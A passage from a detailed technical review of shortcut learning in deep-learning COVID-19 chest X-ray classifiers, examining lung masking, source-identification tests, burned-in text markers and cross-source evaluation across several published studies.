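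For the other two classes, masked lungs did better than boxes. Arias-Londoño and colleagues concluded that removing irrelevant background improves the results, which is true for these classes but not for COVID-19. Their overall accuracy figures are unreliable because the row for whole images repeats the scores for the COVID-19 class. The class scores and test-set sizes imply overall accuracies of about 96%, 89% and 91%.

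With masked lungs, the F1 for COVID-19 was still 78.6, but some of that score may also come from source signal. In t-SNE plots of the networks' features, pneumonia images from CheXpert and from the NIH archive formed separate clusters even though they had the same label. The group acknowledges that images of the same patient may also have ended up in both training and test data. None of the three networks was tested on images from a new hospital, so the masked version, despite its lower score, could do better than the unmasked one elsewhere, equally well or worse.

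### What the explanation maps showed

Arias-Londoño and colleagues preferred the masked version despite its lower COVID-19 score, mainly because of its Grad-CAM maps. With whole images, the network often focused on the corners or the area around the diaphragm. With images cropped to a box around the lungs, it still used areas outside the lungs, but less. With masked images, the bright regions of the maps were inside the lungs.

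This experiment is central to the review by López-Cabrera and colleagues, who looked at explanation maps in 18 studies of COVID-19 classifiers. At least 11 of the studies used whole images, and only one tested its network on external data. In one of the whole-image studies, two radiologists inspected the maps and judged that the network had used areas outside the lungs about half the time. López-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that with whole images or lung boxes, the most influential regions lie outside the lungs.

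The evidence for whole images is fairly good, since several groups found the same thing with different methods. For lung boxes, the review's discussion relies on Arias-Londoño's experiment, whose published maps show one patient per class. The lower score with segmented lungs doesn't prove, as the review claims, that the other versions used features unrelated to the disease, because a mask can also remove diseased lung.

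López-Cabrera and colleagues write that even full lung segmentation does not guarantee that a network will focus on appropriate regions, because hidden features may remain that allow it to score well. López Cabrera and Pérez Díaz (2022) repeat the warning in *Inteligencia artificial explicable, una perspectiva al problema de la clasificación automática* and call for external tests alongside the maps. One external test in the 2021 review supports the warning. A network that used segmented lungs had an AUC of 0.88 for COVID-19 on its internal test and 0.40 on images from Taiwanese hospitals, although the round figures reported for the Taiwanese test suggest that it was very small.

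Explanation maps are least useful when the images are masked, because almost everything outside the lungs is black and the map will nearly always highlight the lungs, whatever the network has learned. A network that recognises an X-ray detector by the noise in the lung area can produce the same map as one that recognises pneumonia.

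## Removing the lungs to see what the rest of the image reveals

Deleting the lungs from every image is a more direct check for shortcut learning than a heat map. If a network can still tell COVID-19 images from the others, something else in the images predicts the label.

### A black square over the chest

Maguolo and Nanni (2020) ran an early version of this test in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They used the Cohen collection, which then had 144 frontal images, along with the NIH archive, CheXpert and ChestXRay (the children's archive from Guangzhou). They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and put a black square in the centre. The largest square, 300 pixels wide, covers 69% of a square image and hides most of the lungs, though strips of lung may still show at the edges.

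They then trained AlexNet, an image network from 2012, to name the dataset each image came from. Because the Cohen collection was so small, they split it into 11 parts and trained 11 networks, each tested on the part left out of its training. As far as the records allowed, they kept all the images uploaded by one doctor in the same part, so that a network couldn't succeed by recognising a hospital it had already seen. These are the AUCs for telling each pair of datasets apart:

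| Pair of datasets | 300-pixel square | 270-pixel square | 240-pixel square, CLAHE, top and bottom cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen / NIH | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Cohen / CheXpert | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Cohen / ChestXRay | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| NIH / CheXpert | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| NIH / ChestXRay | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CheXpert / ChestXRay | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

COVID-19 can't explain the results in the last three rows, since none of those archives contains COVID-19 images. The NIH and CheXpert pair is the most informative because it excludes the ChestXRay images, which show children and are easy to recognise by anatomy. The published counts imply that the test included only 33 different CheXpert images, but an AUC of 0.999 is far too high to be luck.

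The first three rows matter most for COVID-19 classifiers because the Cohen collection supplied most of their positives. The lowest AUC in those rows is 0.92. Maguolo and Nanni compare this with 0.76, the AUC of a well-known network for detecting pneumonia in whole NIH images.

They added CLAHE in the last column because the CheXpert images seemed to have unusually strong contrast, and cropped the top and bottom because an image's proportions might identify its archive. The AUCs hardly changed, but the networks assigned only 59 of the 144 Cohen images to the right dataset, down from 90 with the 270-pixel square, so the preprocessing may have removed some clues to an image's source. The square and the cropping changed along with the contrast, so the experiment can't show the effect of CLAHE alone.

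In a second experiment, the networks again had to separate Cohen images from all others with the centre blacked out, but this time the test negatives came from an archive not used in training. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH negatives, 0.62 with CheXpert negatives and 0.36 with ChestXRay negatives, and the networks labelled nearly every test image as a Cohen image. They had apparently learned what the training negatives looked like and classified anything unfamiliar as COVID-19. The ChestXRay images, which are of children, were even less like the training negatives than the Cohen images were, which would explain the AUC below chance. A ResNet-18 in Turin had made a similar mistake with the lungs visible.

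Maguolo and Nanni point out that the black square also hides any source signal inside the lungs, so their AUCs are a lower bound on how well a network can recognise which dataset an image came from. In the journal version, Maguolo and Nanni (2021) again concluded that several of the usual test protocols were unfair.

### Removing the lungs in steps

A black square is a crude mask, and it doesn't show where in the image the signal is. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) instead followed the outline of the lungs and varied how much of the image they removed. To find the outline, they used a U-Net trained partly on 1,115 PadChest images that they had outlined by hand. It reached a Dice coefficient of 0.974 on images from Montgomery County. They scaled the X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels and trained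 a VGG16, a standard 16-layer image network, on each version of the data.

One series of tests started with only the lungs visible. The group widened the mask by 10, 30, 50, 80, 120 and then 140 pixels to show more of the background. They argued that the AUC should stay level in an unbiased dataset, because the lungs already contain the signs of disease. In the other series, they started with the whole image and blacked out a growing area until the lungs were gone. Here the AUC should fall from its whole-image value to 0.5, though not necessarily in a straight line.

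Both expectations are slightly too strict. If a mask cuts off diseased lung at the edge, widening it brings back real signs of disease. Fluid around the lungs can also remain visible after the lungs are gone. A small rise in the first series or an AUC a little above 0.5 in the second would therefore not prove that there is a shortcut. The actual differences were much larger:

| Dataset | Controls / pneumonia images | Effect of adding background | AUC with lungs fully removed |
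|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest (called BIMCV in the paper) | 6,790 / 2,320 | Steady rise | 0.88 |
| RSNA | 20,672 / 6,012 | Smaller rise | 0.79 |
| CheXpert | 4,878 / 992 | None | 0.74 |

The RSNA result is the least certain, because the U-Net segmented the lungs less accurately in those images and may have left some lung visible. All three tests were about ordinary pneumonia, and each used a single archive, so differences between archives can't explain the scores.

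The group then combined 424 positives from the Cohen collection with the 4,878 CheXpert controls to imitate a typical COVID-19 dataset. Classifier performance did not improve when they added background and barely fell when they removed the lungs. The same thing happened when they added 3,886 pneumonia images from the RSNA set to CheXpert to balance its classes, so the poor quality of many Cohen images can't fully explain the results.

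Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues got a similar result in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening* (2021), using COVIDx, the dataset many groups were using. They trained five networks, including two versions of COVID-Net, to sort images into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. On whole images, the networks were 91% to 93% accurate. Removing the lungs lowered accuracy by 0 to 4.4 percentage points, and removing a whole rectangle around the lungs lowered it by 3.6 to 10. Three of the five networks, including both COVID-Nets, were more accurate with the lungs removed than with only the lungs.

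### Why masking would have left the signal in place

With the Cohen and CheXpert mix, widening the mask beyond the lungs did not raise the network's score, even though the background alone was enough for almost the same score. The most likely reason is that the background added no information that the network couldn't already get from the lungs. If the source signal were only outside the lungs, a network that saw just the lungs would have to rely on signs of disease, and its score should rise as the mask widened and let the shortcut in, as it did on PadChest.

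Two separate cues usually predict better together than either does alone. For example, if each gives an AUC of 0.80 and they are independent within each class, a network that combines them well can reach about 0.88 (assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread). A level curve therefore suggests that the background and the lungs contain the same information, although it is possible that the lungs contained only real signs of COVID-19 that happened to predict the label as well as the source did. The shared information could be contrast, noise and sharpness, which lung masking doesn't change inside the lungs.

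The argument is weaker if the score from the lungs alone is close to perfect, since adding the background can barely raise it. But a near-perfect score would also be a reason to suspect source signal, because radiologists miss many cases on X-rays.

Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues concluded that the bias in the mixed datasets was spread over the whole image. If so, lung masking could not have removed it. On PadChest, masking would probably have removed part of the problem, because the background did contribute something there.

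### Checks on the mask and the contrast

The shape of the mask could have revealed the label. Pneumonia blurs the edge of the lungs, so a U-Net may outline diseased lungs less accurately, giving the masks a different shape in sick patients. To test this, the group repeated the PadChest experiment with rectangles the size of the lungs in place of lung-shaped masks. The results were similar, so the network probably didn't rely on the mask's shape. This doesn't settle whether the shape matters when only the lungs are visible.

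They also applied CLAHE to all the PadChest images, and again the results didn't change, so the network's success without lungs did not depend on contrast differences that CLAHE can remove. But PadChest comes from one hospital, where such differences are probably smaller than between archives. Maguolo and Nanni's experiment is more relevant to CLAHE's effect on differences between archives, though it lacks a clean comparison. Neither check covered the mix with COVID-19 images.

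The group had a specific reason to suspect grey levels. Before training these networks, they had compared the images' histograms, which record what share of the pixels has each grey level. They measured the difference between two histograms with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the shares of pixels at a given grey level in the two images, and m is the average of p and q, the distance is

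d = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) ),

where the sums run over all grey levels and a term with a share of zero counts as zero. The distance is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no grey level in common. If one image is half black and half white and another is entirely black, the distance is 0.56.

The group calculated this distance for every pair in a sample of about 1,000 pneumonia images and 1,000 controls from each archive. They then plotted the images as points on a plane, placing those with similar histograms close together. They did this for the whole image, the background and the lungs.

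In PadChest and the RSNA set, the plots for the backgrounds showed distinct clusters made up mostly of pneumonia images or mostly of controls. The lungs differed less between the two groups, which is surprising if the histograms reflect disease, since pneumonia whitens the lungs. The sick patients' images seem to have differed in exposure, processing or framing. In CheXpert, the backgrounds showed no clear differences, yet the network still reached an AUC of 0.74 on images with the lungs removed.

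A histogram doesn't record where pixels are, so a wire or a letter barely changes it. The CheXpert network may have used objects like these, or the texture of the image. On PadChest, the network could presumably use such cues too, which would explain why CLAHE made no difference even though the backgrounds had different grey levels.

### Would a network with lungs to look at use these cues?

Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, accept that Maguolo and Nanni proved that mixed datasets contain bias. But they don't think the test shows that this bias strongly affects a network given images that include the lungs. They argue that a deep network is very flexible and may learn "even tiny dataset particularities" if the relevant part of the image is missing. Their own networks had done fairly well on an external test, giving them some reason to doubt that shortcuts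 always dominate.

They are right that a high score without lungs shows only that a shortcut is available. Sadre and colleagues' heat maps give this objection some support. With the lungs visible, the maps mostly highlighted the lungs, and with the lungs removed, they shifted to places such as the stomach and arms. But such maps can't rule out that the lungs themselves contain clues to an image's source.

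Networks trained on whole images provide a better test. *How intra-source imbalanced datasets impact the performance of deep learning for COVID-19* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used two datasets, each with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In the mixed-source dataset, QaTa-COV19, the 3,761 positives came from five sources and the 3,761 negatives from seven others. The comparison dataset had 2,461 images of each class, all from the Valencia region's image bank.

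The group trained a VGG16 on whole QaTa-COV19 images and tested it on whole images from Valencia. The AUC was 0.50, and in the first run the network labelled every Valencia image as positive. Its training data had included positives from Valencia but none of the negatives from the same image bank. The network had therefore probably learned to treat Valencia images as COVID-19, even though it had seen complete lungs throughout training. In two examples, an explanation method showed that it had focused on a side marker and other areas outside the lungs.

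In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained a DenseNet-121 on whole PadChest images to detect five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. They then removed the lungs from the test images without retraining the network. For all five conditions, it did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. On the lung-only images, it was near or below chance for three conditions, including pneumonia.

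Part of this gap may arise because an X-ray with the lungs blacked out looks more like an ordinary X-ray than a pair of lungs on a black background does. The network's internal features fit this explanation. Their similarity to the features of the original images was 0.90 for images without lungs and 0.76 for lung-only images, where 1 means that the features point in exactly the same direction. The unfamiliar look of lung-only images could therefore explain some of the network's poor performance on them, but not its good performance on images without lungs.

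More recent models show similar behaviour. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about medical images. The models still reported the finding on 41% to 62% of images after researchers had erased the area that showed it, but they never reported it on a blank image.

### Sick patients also differ outside the lungs

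Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues got an AUC of 0.88 on PadChest images with the lungs removed. The images all came from one hospital and were all PA views, so neither differences between hospitals nor the usual difference in patient position can explain the score. They suggest that a hospital may send patients with suspected disease to a different area, with different X-ray equipment. In that case, a network could learn to recognise the machine.

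Treatment and monitoring also leave visible traces. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one of the main concepts a model used to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images was "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and ECG leads. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network for detecting collapsed lungs in the NIH archive that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. Doctors insert the drain to treat a collapsed lung, so the network did best on patients who had already been diagnosed.

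Age and sex could help too, since bones and body shape reveal something about both. Sourget and colleagues estimated how much by predicting each condition from only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. For pneumonia, this gave an AUC of 0.60. Networks trained and tested on images without the rectangle around the lungs reached at least 0.74, so these three facts can account for only part of their success. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found just 2 of the 35 cases of disease, so the networks were using something a doctor would not normally use for a diagnosis.

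These differences between patients complicate the COVID-19 results. In the mix from the Cohen collection and CheXpert, the positives may have been sicker than the controls, with more equipment on the chest, so some of the score on images without lungs could reflect severity or treatment. Source alone can't explain the COVIDx results, because most of the normal and pneumonia images came from the RSNA set and the networks could still tell them apart without lungs.

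Zhang and colleagues' two datasets give an idea of how much such differences matter. They removed the rectangle around the lungs and trained new networks on what was left:

| Dataset | AUC, whole images | AUC, lungs boxed out |
|---|---|---|
| QaTa-COV19, separate sources for each class | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Valencia image bank, both classes | 0.734 | 0.525 |

In the Valencia data, the area outside the rectangle was almost useless for detecting COVID-19. Infected and uninfected patients there evidently didn't differ enough in equipment, build or position for the network to tell them apart. This counts against the idea that a network will always find some tiny cue in images without lungs. But the Valencia dataset was smaller, so the network may have missed weak cues that it would have found with more images.

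Positive and negative patients differed more in QaTa-COV19 than in the Valencia data, because the QaTa-COV19 negatives included children from Guangzhou. But the children were in the dataset only because its negatives came from different places than its positives, so this difference also results from mixing sources.

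## Asking a network to name the source before and after lung masking

Experiments with black squares and deleted lungs showed that the background of a chest X-ray can reveal its source, but not how much of that signal disappears when only the lungs are kept. In 2021, Teixeira and colleagues tried to measure this by training networks to identify the source of an image, first with whole images and then with masked ones. The black-square experiment was one of their main reasons for the study, and Loris Nanni had worked on both.

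### Eight sources, three diagnoses

The group collected 2,678 images and sorted them into COVID-19, lung opacity (pneumonia from any other cause) and normal.

| Source | COVID-19 | Lung opacity | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen collection | 418 | 140 | 16 |
| RSNA set | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actualmed | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Figure 1 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Four smaller sources | 0 | 19 | 0 |

The Cohen collection supplied 83% of the COVID-19 images, and the RSNA set supplied 92% of the others. This is a mixed-source dataset with a little source overlap between the two classes, because 156 Cohen images are in the class without COVID-19.

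The group used three standard image networks (VGG16, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3), pretrained on ordinary photographs. They made the masks with their own U-Net (Dice 0.982) and corrected some by hand. They also cropped the masked images to the lungs and resized them to 300 × 300 pixels, which changed the scale of the lungs.

They did not equalize the grey levels. But during training they randomly varied brightness and contrast by up to 20%, which should make a network less likely to rely on small differences in exposure.

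### Naming the source

For the source-classification test, the group replaced the diagnoses with three new labels: Cohen, RSNA and Other, which combined the six remaining sources. The test set had 121 Cohen images, 386 RSNA images and 29 from other sources. These are the F1 scores:

| Network | Cohen, whole | Cohen, masked | RSNA, whole | RSNA, masked | Average, whole | Average, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
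| VGG16 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

The averages cover only Cohen and RSNA, because Teixeira and colleagues thought it unfair to compare a mixture of six sources with a single one. With masking, the best average fell from 0.93 to 0.78. They concluded that masking makes the sources harder to tell apart but leaves a strong bias, since the networks could still identify RSNA images with an F1 of 0.91.

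The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because RSNA images made up 72% of the test set, and a program that always answered "RSNA" would have scored 0.84.

The Cohen scores may also be slightly too high. In the diagnosis experiments, the group kept all images of a patient on the same side of the split between training and test data, but they describe the split for the source test only as random. A network may therefore have recognised some patients from the training data.

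### What a COVID-19 detector would score on the same test

A network can do fairly well on this test just by detecting COVID-19, and the published counts let us estimate how well. A network that detected the disease perfectly but picked up nothing else about an image's source would score highest by labeling every COVID-19 image "Cohen" and every other image "RSNA".

If the test set had the same mix of diagnoses as the full database, about 88 of the 121 Cohen images and 24 of the 29 Other images showed COVID-19. The imaginary network would label those 112 images "Cohen" and be right for 88 of them. Its precision for Cohen would be 88/112 and its recall 88/121, so its F1 would be 0.76. It would label the other 424 images "RSNA" and be right for 386 of them, so its F1 for RSNA would be 0.95.

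A realistic detector would make mistakes. The group's best COVID-19 classifiers for masked images had an F1 of 0.83. If a detector with that F1 had equal precision and recall, and its false alarms were spread evenly over the images without COVID-19, it would score about 0.64 for Cohen and 0.91 for RSNA.

| | Cohen | RSNA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, whole images | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Perfect COVID-19 detector | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
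| COVID-19 detector with an F1 of 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| VGG16, masked images | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Always "RSNA" | 0 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

With whole images, VGG16 named the source clearly better than a perfect COVID-19 detector could, so it must have used something other than the diagnosis. With masked images, it scored 0.78, almost exactly what a detector as good as the group's own would score, so this result doesn't prove that source signal survived masking.

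This doesn't prove that masking removed the source signal either. The classifiers with an F1 of 0.83 were trained on the same mixed-source data, so they may have scored that well partly by recognising the source. If so, the two results agree because both sets of networks used the same shortcut. The drop from 0.93 to 0.78 could also have another cause. Masks that cut away diseased lung would make COVID-19 harder to detect, which would remove a legitimate clue to the source.

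Teixeira and colleagues call for a larger and more comprehensive database to separate the two effects, but their own data allowed a partial check. They could have reported how often the networks distinguished the 140 lung-opacity images in the Cohen collection from the 1,000 in the RSNA set. The networks could not have used signs of COVID-19 to tell these images apart, although they might have used differences in severity or in the type of pneumonia.

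Most images in both Other and the Cohen collection show COVID-19, so disease alone does little to distinguish the two sources. VGG16 recognised Other with an F1 of 0.61 on whole images and 0 on masked ones, and InceptionV3 fell from 0.53 to 0.24, which suggests that masking removed some real source signal. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 29 test images, and ResNet50V2 scored 0 on whole images and 0.07 on masked ones.

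Later groups ran source tests on large archives that share many diagnoses. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to distinguish four such archives, with near-perfect accuracy. They used only PA views, so the network couldn't rely on the direction of the beam. They did not mask the images, but Dack and Dai did, using the same four archives. Their ResNet-50 had an F1 of 0.99 on images that showed only the lungs, heart and adjacent large vessels. Differences in disease could hardly produce a score that high, so a lot of source signal can survive masking, at least between these archives. Their networks also had far more training data, with 100,000 images per archive.

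### Two readings of a fall in accuracy

The group also compared diagnosis with and without masking. The test set had 95 COVID-19, 231 lung opacity and 193 normal images. Each cell gives the F1 score for whole images, then for masked images.

| Network | COVID-19 | Lung opacity | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
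| InceptionV3 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 0.92 |

With lung masking, the best score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 to 0.83 and the best for lung opacity from 0.91 to 0.89, while the normal class barely changed. Teixeira and colleagues had expected masking to improve the results. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction, gave p = 0.019 for the fall.

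The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. It matches a test on the nine pairs of scores in the table, and those pairs are not independent, because all three networks used the same images and a mistake in one class usually affects another. The group also reports a Bayes factor of 2.1, which is weak support because it means the data are only about twice as likely if masking lowers the scores as if it makes no difference. The COVID-19 scores of two networks fell by 0.11 to 0.13, which is more persuasive than either statistic.

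The scores may have dropped because masking removed a shortcut. Teixeira and colleagues favour this explanation and consider the lower scores more realistic. Alternatively, masking may have removed evidence of disease. Their U-Net left out the part of the lung that overlaps the heart, so any pneumonia visible there disappeared from the masked images. They also suspected that their hand-drawn masks were less accurate because no radiologist had made them.

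The second reading remains possible even when the Dice coefficient is high. Suppose the lungs cover 10,000 pixels and the mask misses 300 of them. Dice is still 2 × 9,700 / (9,700 + 10,000) = 0.985, but the missing 300 pixels could contain the entire patch of pneumonia. Other groups used much less accurate masks. In *Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* (2020), a U-Net fine-tuned on 800 outlined COVIDx images had a Dice coefficient of 0.835.

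The differences between classes fit the loss of a shortcut better than the loss of diseased lung. Most lung-opacity images and nearly all normal ones came from the RSNA set, so knowing the source would help little in telling those two classes apart but a great deal in identifying COVID-19. If masking removed source signal, the COVID-19 scores should therefore have fallen most, and they did. If the masks had mainly cut away diseased lung, the lung-opacity scores should have fallen more than they did, unless COVID-19 affects parts of the lung that the masks are more likely to miss.

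The differences between networks suggest the same conclusion. InceptionV3's COVID-19 score fell by only 0.03, while VGG16's fell by 0.11 with the same masks, leaving the two with equal scores. Perhaps VGG16 had relied more on shortcuts in the whole images. But the group reports only one result per network, and with 95 COVID-19 images, a difference of 0.03 amounts to about three images.

Sadre and colleagues found that their COVIDx networks largely didn't need the lungs, yet the accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell by about 2% when the images showed only the lungs. Since the networks had so little need of the lungs, losing a little lung at the edge of a mask is unlikely to explain that drop. A lost shortcut is the more plausible cause, and is probably also the main cause of the drop that Teixeira and colleagues found.

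The two readings would be easier to tell apart on a dataset whose classes share the same sources. Masking would then remove little source signal, so a fall in performance would mostly reflect lost evidence of disease. It would also help to have radiologists check whether they can still see the pneumonia in the masked images.

### Burned-in text

Lettering is an obvious candidate for the lost shortcut. To find out which parts of the images the networks relied on, Teixeira and colleagues used Grad-CAM and LIME. LIME divides an image into patches, hides random combinations of them and estimates which patches most raise the probability of the network's answer. They tried 1,000 combinations per image and kept the five most influential patches. They applied both methods to every test image and merged the results into one heat map per class and network, so they couldn't pick only the examples that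 suited their argument.

For whole images, the maps often highlighted the two upper corners, where lettering is common. The LIME maps for lung opacity and normal images showed that VGG16 and InceptionV3 hardly used the lungs. A merged map can't show whether the network used text or something else in the same corner, such as a shoulder or the image border, but individual Grad-CAM maps did highlight lettering.

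Teixeira and colleagues conjecture that a network could have treated the words "AP Portable" as a sign of disease. X-rays of patients too ill to stand often come from portable machines and carry these words, and most of the portable images in their database showed COVID-19 or lung opacity. The team did not report how many images in each class had this label or test the networks with the label erased.

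*Data Augmentation using Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) for GAN-based Detection of Pneumonia* describes a similar pattern in COVIDx, where COVID-19 images have annotations at the top left and pneumonia images have the letter "R" on the left. The evidence is a few sample images.

The best evidence that markers affect predictions comes from *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The marker style typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This shows that the networks used the markers, but not how much accuracy the networks would have lost if trained on images without markers.

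Several groups removed text from the images, but none of them measured that loss for COVID-19:

- Wang and colleagues also trimmed the top 8% of every image for the original COVID-Net, but they give no results for untrimmed images.
- Bhuiyan, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning-based analysis of COVID-19 X-ray images*, located text with character-recognition software and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, a technique called inpainting. They combined this with CLAHE, histogram equalization and noise filtering. Their classifier was 95% accurate on an internal test, and the comparisons they describe vary the network, not the text removal.
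- Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, trained a second network to find and paint over small areas that the classifier relied on.

Müller and colleagues' method is the most general, because nobody has to specify in advance what the shortcut looks like. One part of the second network produces a map A, with values near 1 where it wants to change the image I, and another part produces replacement pixels R. The classifier then receives

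I′ = A · R + (1 − A) · I.

The second network learns to make the classifier fail, but is penalised if it changes more than a set share of the image. It can therefore remove a small marker with little penalty, but not a whole lung. In a test with ordinary photographs, the researchers added a coloured dot to the training images that revealed the class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 28.5%, and the method raised it to 70.5%.

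With a limit of 0.25% of the image, the method removed letters and markers from chest X-rays, and the classifier's Grad-CAM maps shifted from the corners towards the lungs. But the group had no X-ray test set without shortcuts, so they couldn't measure whether diagnosis improved. The method also isn't designed for signals spread over the whole image, such as contrast or noise.

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) made a proper comparison of text removal for a different task, telling AP from PA views. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, they trained networks on original images, images with the text painted over, and images with black boxes over the text. The network trained on original images did significantly worse once the text was removed, so it had been relying on the text labels. The networks trained without text did well with either removal method.

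This shows that networks use such labels when they are available, which makes the "AP Portable" conjecture plausible. It also shows that removing the labels has limits, because a network can still recognise an AP view from the anatomy. If AP views are more common among COVID-19 patients, erasing the words leaves the shortcut in place.

Removing text can create a new cue. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* gives the example of "left" and "right" markers, which technicians place on the matching side of the knee. The position of a black box over the marker would still reveal the side, so the researchers cropped the images instead. On chest X-rays, the position of the boxes could also reveal the source if each hospital puts its text in a different place.

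Lung masking is therefore the only available test of how much text contributed to the accuracy of COVID-19 classifiers. It is a crude test because it removes much else along with the text. The answer also seems to depend on the dataset, since Dhont and colleagues found that masking COVIDx images left the scores unchanged.

### Training on one set of COVID-19 sources, testing on another

Teixeira and colleagues regarded their cross-source experiment as the least biased part of the study. They split the masked images into two halves whose COVID-19 cases came from different sources, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves.

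| | Half 1 | Half 2 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 418 from Cohen | 51 from Actualmed, 34 from Figure 1 |
| Negative, RSNA set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Negative, elsewhere | 156 from Cohen | 19 from four small sources |

InceptionV3 did best, with F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.70 for the two directions (0.74 on average) and an AUC of 0.9. The group attributes the lower score to the small number of COVID-19 images in the second half, and concludes that the network "is indeed identifying COVID-19 and not the database source".

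That conclusion doesn't follow, because both halves contain RSNA images and all of those are negative. Suppose a network learns only to recognise RSNA images and labels everything else COVID-19. On the first half it would flag all 574 Cohen images, 418 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.84. On the second half it would flag 104 images, 85 of them correctly, for an F1 of 0.90. Its AUC would be 0.93 on the first half and 0.99 on the second. A network that had learned nothing about COVID-19 could therefore beat every score the group reports.

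The group acknowledges that sharing the RSNA set makes the experiment "not completely bias-free", but this understates the problem. The results are far better than guessing, since labelling every image COVID-19 would give an F1 of 0.42 on the first half and 0.14 on the second. The networks therefore learned something that carries over to new sources of COVID-19 images, but it could be the appearance of COVID-19, the appearance of RSNA images, or both.

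The risk is greater when training on the second half. Only 19 of its 1,104 images contradict the rule "not RSNA means COVID-19", so a network that learns only this rule will make few training errors. In the first half, 156 of 1,574 images contradict it, so learning to recognize the disease can reduce training errors more.

The 156 Cohen negatives could have helped to show what a network trained on the second half had learned. If it labelled most of them COVID-19, it had probably learned to recognise RSNA images, and if it labelled most of them negative, it had probably learned something about the disease. But Teixeira and colleagues do not report the results separately by source. They also ran this experiment only on masked images, so it can't show whether masking made the networks better at recognising COVID-19 from a new source.

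## Masking and equalization on COVIDx and the Valencia data

Unlike Teixeira and colleagues, Dhont and colleagues tested the same networks on images from new sources with and without lung masking, and they included a dataset in which both classes came from the same place. They also equalized every image, which Teixeira and colleagues had not done.

### Four datasets from two collections

The group started with the two-class COVIDx dataset, in which only the negatives come from the RSNA set, and X-rays from the Valencia region's image bank. They kept only the Valencia images taken on the same day as a PCR test, the standard swab test for the virus's genetic material. The Valencia negatives include healthy lungs and lungs with other kinds of pneumonia.

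They then made two more mixed-source datasets by exchanging the classes. One combined the Valencia positives with the RSNA negatives, and the other the COVIDx positives with the Valencia negatives. Every test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images, and the exchanged datasets reused the same test images.

Four of the five networks (VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201) were standard ones pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the group trained all their layers further on each dataset. The fifth, COVID-Net, was available only in a version already trained on COVIDx, so the group could test it but not retrain it. They resized every image to 512 × 512 pixels, scaled the grey levels to between 0 and 1, and applied histogram equalization.

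### The same patients with different negatives

These are the internal test results on whole images, with precision first and recall second:

| Network | Valencia, both classes | COVIDx | Valencia positives, RSNA negatives | COVIDx positives, Valencia negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.98 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.85 |
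| InceptionV3 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.98 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.84 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.84 |

The networks found 59% to 71% of the infected Valencia patients when the negatives also came from Valencia, and 98% to 100% of the same patients when the negatives came from the RSNA set. The positive test images were the same in both cases, so severity can't explain the difference. The networks must have learned to tell Valencia images from RSNA images, even though every image had been equalized.

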